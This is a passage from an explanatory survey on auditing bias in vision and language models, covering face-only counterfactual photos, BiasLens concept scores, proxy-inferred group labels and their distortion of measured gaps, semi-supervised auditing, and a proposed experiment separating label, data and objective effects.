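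To limit such side effects, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face and instructs the editor to keep the background, pose, clothes, expression and approximate age. It then has a model choose between two versions of the same photograph in questions about income, education and perceived safety. This avoids a weakness of the association tests, in which suits could stand in for men. But it also leaves out real harm that arises through clothing. If a hiring model favours people in suits and more men than women wear them, women may lose out even though changing the face alone has no effect.

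These tests need no class labels, but someone has to choose the attribute and check the edited pictures.

### Concept tests for language models

Bias tests for language models usually rely on sentences that people have written or labelled. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiasLens, a method that uses automatically generated sentences instead. The auditor chooses a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female".

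BiasLens has GPT-4o write sentences that contain the target concept. It then trains a linear classifier at each layer of the language model under test to distinguish activations for these sentences from activations for random web text. The classifier's weights give a direction that represents the concept.

It then runs the model twice on a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person". In the second run, it pushes the activations along the concept's direction at every layer until the classifiers detect the concept with 99.9% confidence. A sparse autoencoder, like the one in ConceptScope, converts the final activations of both runs into lists of features. After normalisation, the difference between the two lists is the concept's vector $C$.

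BiasLens does the same for the reference concepts and calculates

$$S=\big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{male}})-\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{female}})\big|.$$

If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.10. Swapping them would give the same score, so an auditor who wants to know which gender the model associates with doctors has to look at the two similarities separately.

For the language model Gemma 2 2B, "surgery" scored 0.11 for public versus private insurance, and "illness" scored 0.10 for male versus female. Gao and colleagues interpret such scores as bias, but it is hard to judge how large they are without the scores of concepts that should be unrelated.

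BiasLens's agreement with older measures varies by model and measure, although the paper's abstract reports a correlation of over 0.85. Gao and colleagues compared the scores of six concepts from reviews, such as food and service, using positive and negative sentiment as the references. On three language models, the scores' rank correlation with differences in F1 score was 0.94, 0.94 and 0.71, while their rank correlation with differences in the true positive rate was 0.14, 0.89 and −0.94. Older measures also disagree with one another on some models, so disagreement with one of them does not prove BiasLens wrong. In a test of gender and occupation, which is closer to social bias, the correlation with an association test for sentences ranged from 0.42 to 0.79.

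BiasLens requires no hand-labelled test set, but someone has to name the concepts, and stereotypes in the sentences GPT-4o writes about them could affect the result. If most of the sentences about doctors mention men, the direction for "doctor" will partly represent "male". The model under test would then appear biased because of those sentences.

### Inferring who belongs to which group

When nobody has recorded group membership, companies often predict it with another model. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Meta, which has inferred race from postal codes to measure racial fairness. The inferences contain errors, which change the measured gap between groups.

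Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, the groups are the same size, and the model that infers gender assigns the wrong gender to a random 10% of each group. The inferred men are then 90% men and 10% women, so their measured accuracy is $0.9\times90+0.1\times80=89\%$. For the inferred women it is $0.9\times80+0.1\times90=81\%$, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of the true 10.

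If the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, the general rule is

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}\times(1-e_1-e_2),$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of people in each inferred group who do not belong there. This agrees with the limit on the error that Zhu, Yao and colleagues prove. It also shows why inference works badly for small groups. If women make up only 10% of the people and the model still misassigns a random 10% of each gender, half of the inferred women are men, and the measured gap falls to 4.9 points.

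An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage by dividing 8 by 0.8. Zhu, Yao and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate these rates without true group labels by comparing the predictions of three suitable models. In the simplest case, the three models' errors must be independent within each true group. The models can be quite inaccurate, which the researchers consider an advantage because accurate guesses about individuals would invade their privacy.

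The rule fails if errors in assigning gender are related to whether the classifier is correct. Suppose again that the classifier is 90% accurate for 100 men and 80% accurate for 100 women, and that ten of each are assigned to the wrong group. If the ten women counted as men were all classified correctly and the ten men counted as women were all classified incorrectly, the measured accuracies become 100% for men and 70% for women, a gap of 30 points. If instead the ten women were classified incorrectly and the ten men correctly, the measured accuracies become 80% for men and 90% for women, so the classifier appears to favour women by 10 points. In every case, 10% of people are assigned to the wrong group.

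Real errors often depend on the outcome. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) studied 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postal code, age and gender, and inferred their race from their name and address. This inference classified 32% of the Black voters as white.

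Black voters' monthly premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters' when voters were grouped by reported race. To isolate the effect of misassignment, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their reported group. The gap between the inferred groups then shrank to $1.71, as the rule predicts. But with actual premiums, the gap between the inferred groups was $3.42, larger than the true gap. The inference method tends to assign people to their neighbourhood's majority group, so the voters it labelled Black came disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher.

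Inferring a group from pictures is also less reliable when the attribute varies continuously, as skin tone and age do. Many pictures then lie near the classifier's cutoff, so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to compare how often attributes occurred in training pictures and in generated ones. In the CelebA experiment, the average difference was 3.25 percentage points for continuous attributes and 0.71 for the others.

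Auditors should also avoid using the encoder they are testing to infer people's groups. If it represents some women poorly, it may both misclassify their gender and make errors on the main task, so the two kinds of error would be correlated.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

An audit may find that an encoder separates two kinds of picture, or that its loss is high for a third, but an auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether either finding is a problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proves a version of this limit that holds even with class labels.

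One example uses coloured handwritten digits. The label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time and with its colour 85% of the time. In one version, shape determines the label, and colour is a spurious feature whose reliability differs between two sources of data. In the other version, colour determines the label and shape is spurious. Both versions produce the same data once the two sources are mixed, so no algorithm that receives only the mixture can identify the spurious feature. One method that tries to reconstruct the sources scored 67% when shape determined the label and 18% when colour did.

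Records of where or when each picture was taken can help identify spurious features, because a feature whose link to the label changes from hospital to hospital is probably spurious. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that such differences are sufficient if, roughly, every spurious feature varies between at least some of the sources. But a stable link can still be unfair. If nurses are mostly women in every hospital, comparing hospitals will not flag a model that associates women with nursing.

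Whether a separation is unfair also depends on what people do with the model. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) reports that gender and family relationship had far more influence than education or occupation on an SSL model of the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records. This would be worrying in a model for screening job applicants but could be useful in one for studying households.

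Even when auditors know the group and the task, they need a norm to judge whether a model is biased. Suppose 50% of the applicants in one group and 30% in another would repay a loan, and a bank approves exactly those who would. The bank satisfies a norm of equal error rates, because it makes no errors for either group, but violates a norm of equal approval rates, because its approval rates differ by 20 points. Unlabelled data cannot determine which norm should apply.

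### How a small labelled sample helps

Once auditors have chosen a group, a task and a norm, they may need only a few hundred labels. Suppose they check a classifier's output for 200 people in each group and find accuracies of 90% and 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$10\pm1.96\times100\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx10\pm7\text{ points}.$$

The true gap is therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. That range is enough to conclude that a gap exists, but the gap's size is still uncertain. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,400 people per group.

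Unlabelled data can make the estimated gap more precise. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use the labelled sample to learn, within each group, how the true outcome depends on the model's score and other recorded information. They then estimate the missing outcomes for everyone else and use these estimates to calculate the gap. In audits of health records and medical images, this roughly halved the variance. In the example above, the interval would shrink from ±7 to ±5 points, as it would with twice as many labels.

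That saving is worthwhile in medicine. Gao and Gronsbell estimate that labelling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, so labelling another 400 would take between 13 and 100 hours. But their method requires that everyone's group is known, that the labelled people are a random sample, and that the labels are correct. If the annotators are harsher on one group, as in the earlier example of abusive posts, the estimated gap between groups will be more precise but still wrong.

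### An experiment to separate labels, data and objective

Auditing a finished model can reveal a gap between groups, but rarely its cause. To find it, researchers would have to vary the possible causes separately, as in the following design for the example of photographs of doctors.

Researchers would start with a large collection of photographs of doctors and nurses whose occupation and gender are known. They would make two training sets of the same size from it. In the balanced set, half of the people in each occupation are women. In the skewed set, 80% of the doctors are men and 80% of the nurses are women. They would also make two sets of labels, one correct and one in which 30% of the female doctors are labeled "nurse".

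Two sets of images, two sets of labels and two kinds of training give eight combinations, but only six differ because SSL does not use the labels. The researchers would train several encoders for each of the six, with the same architecture, augmentations and amount of compute. They would then freeze each encoder, fit a linear probe using the same correct and balanced labels, and measure how much more often it recognises male doctors than female ones. The gaps in this table are in percentage points and are invented to show how to read the results.

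| Training | Balanced images | Skewed images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, correct labels | 2 | 6 |
| Supervised, biased labels | 5 | 12 |
| SSL | 4 | 9 |

The effect of the labels is the difference between the two supervised rows, which is 3 points with balanced images and 6 with skewed ones. Labels and data interact, since biased labels have a larger effect when the images are also skewed. The effect of the data is the difference between the columns, which is 4 points for supervised training with correct labels and 5 for SSL, so the objective and the data interact by 1 point. With balanced images and correct labels, switching from supervised training to SSL adds 2 points. In these invented results, SSL is fairer than training on biased labels but less fair than training on correct ones.

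The 2 points would apply only to the pretext task and augmentations used. The researchers would have to repeat the SSL row with other pretext tasks to learn how much the choice of task matters, and test an untrained network as a baseline. To measure how much label bias reaches SSL through filtering, they could also discard the photographs labelled "nurse" from a collection meant to show only doctors, then train another SSL encoder on the rest.

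Small interactions would be hard to detect. The 1-point interaction combines four gaps, and if their errors were independent, measuring it to within ±1 point would take about 38,000 test photographs per gender. Testing every encoder on the same photographs would reduce this number, because different encoders often fail on the same pictures. The researchers would also need enough training runs to distinguish the effects from random variation between runs.

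Probing with correct labels measures only the information each encoder has kept. Fitting a second set of probes with skewed or biased labels would show how much harm the final task's own data add. It would also test a skewed probe on a balanced encoder, the combination missing from the mediation analysis by Maity and colleagues.

Published experiments cover some of the six cells, though with other datasets and measures. Maity and colleagues trained SSL encoders on balanced data and on data with one rare class. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues covered four cells by training both supervised and SSL encoders on balanced and imbalanced data, but they reported accuracy averaged over all classes instead of gaps between groups. Hamidieh and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy for both kinds of encoder on skewed data, and for SSL encoders on rebalanced data. Meta's comparisons of SEER with other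 models only partly separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective.

None of these studies trained encoders on labels that were wrong specifically for one group, and neither did most of the label-noise experiments described earlier. The two cells with biased labels therefore remain the largest gap, and without results for them researchers cannot tell how much bias SSL avoids by ignoring labels.
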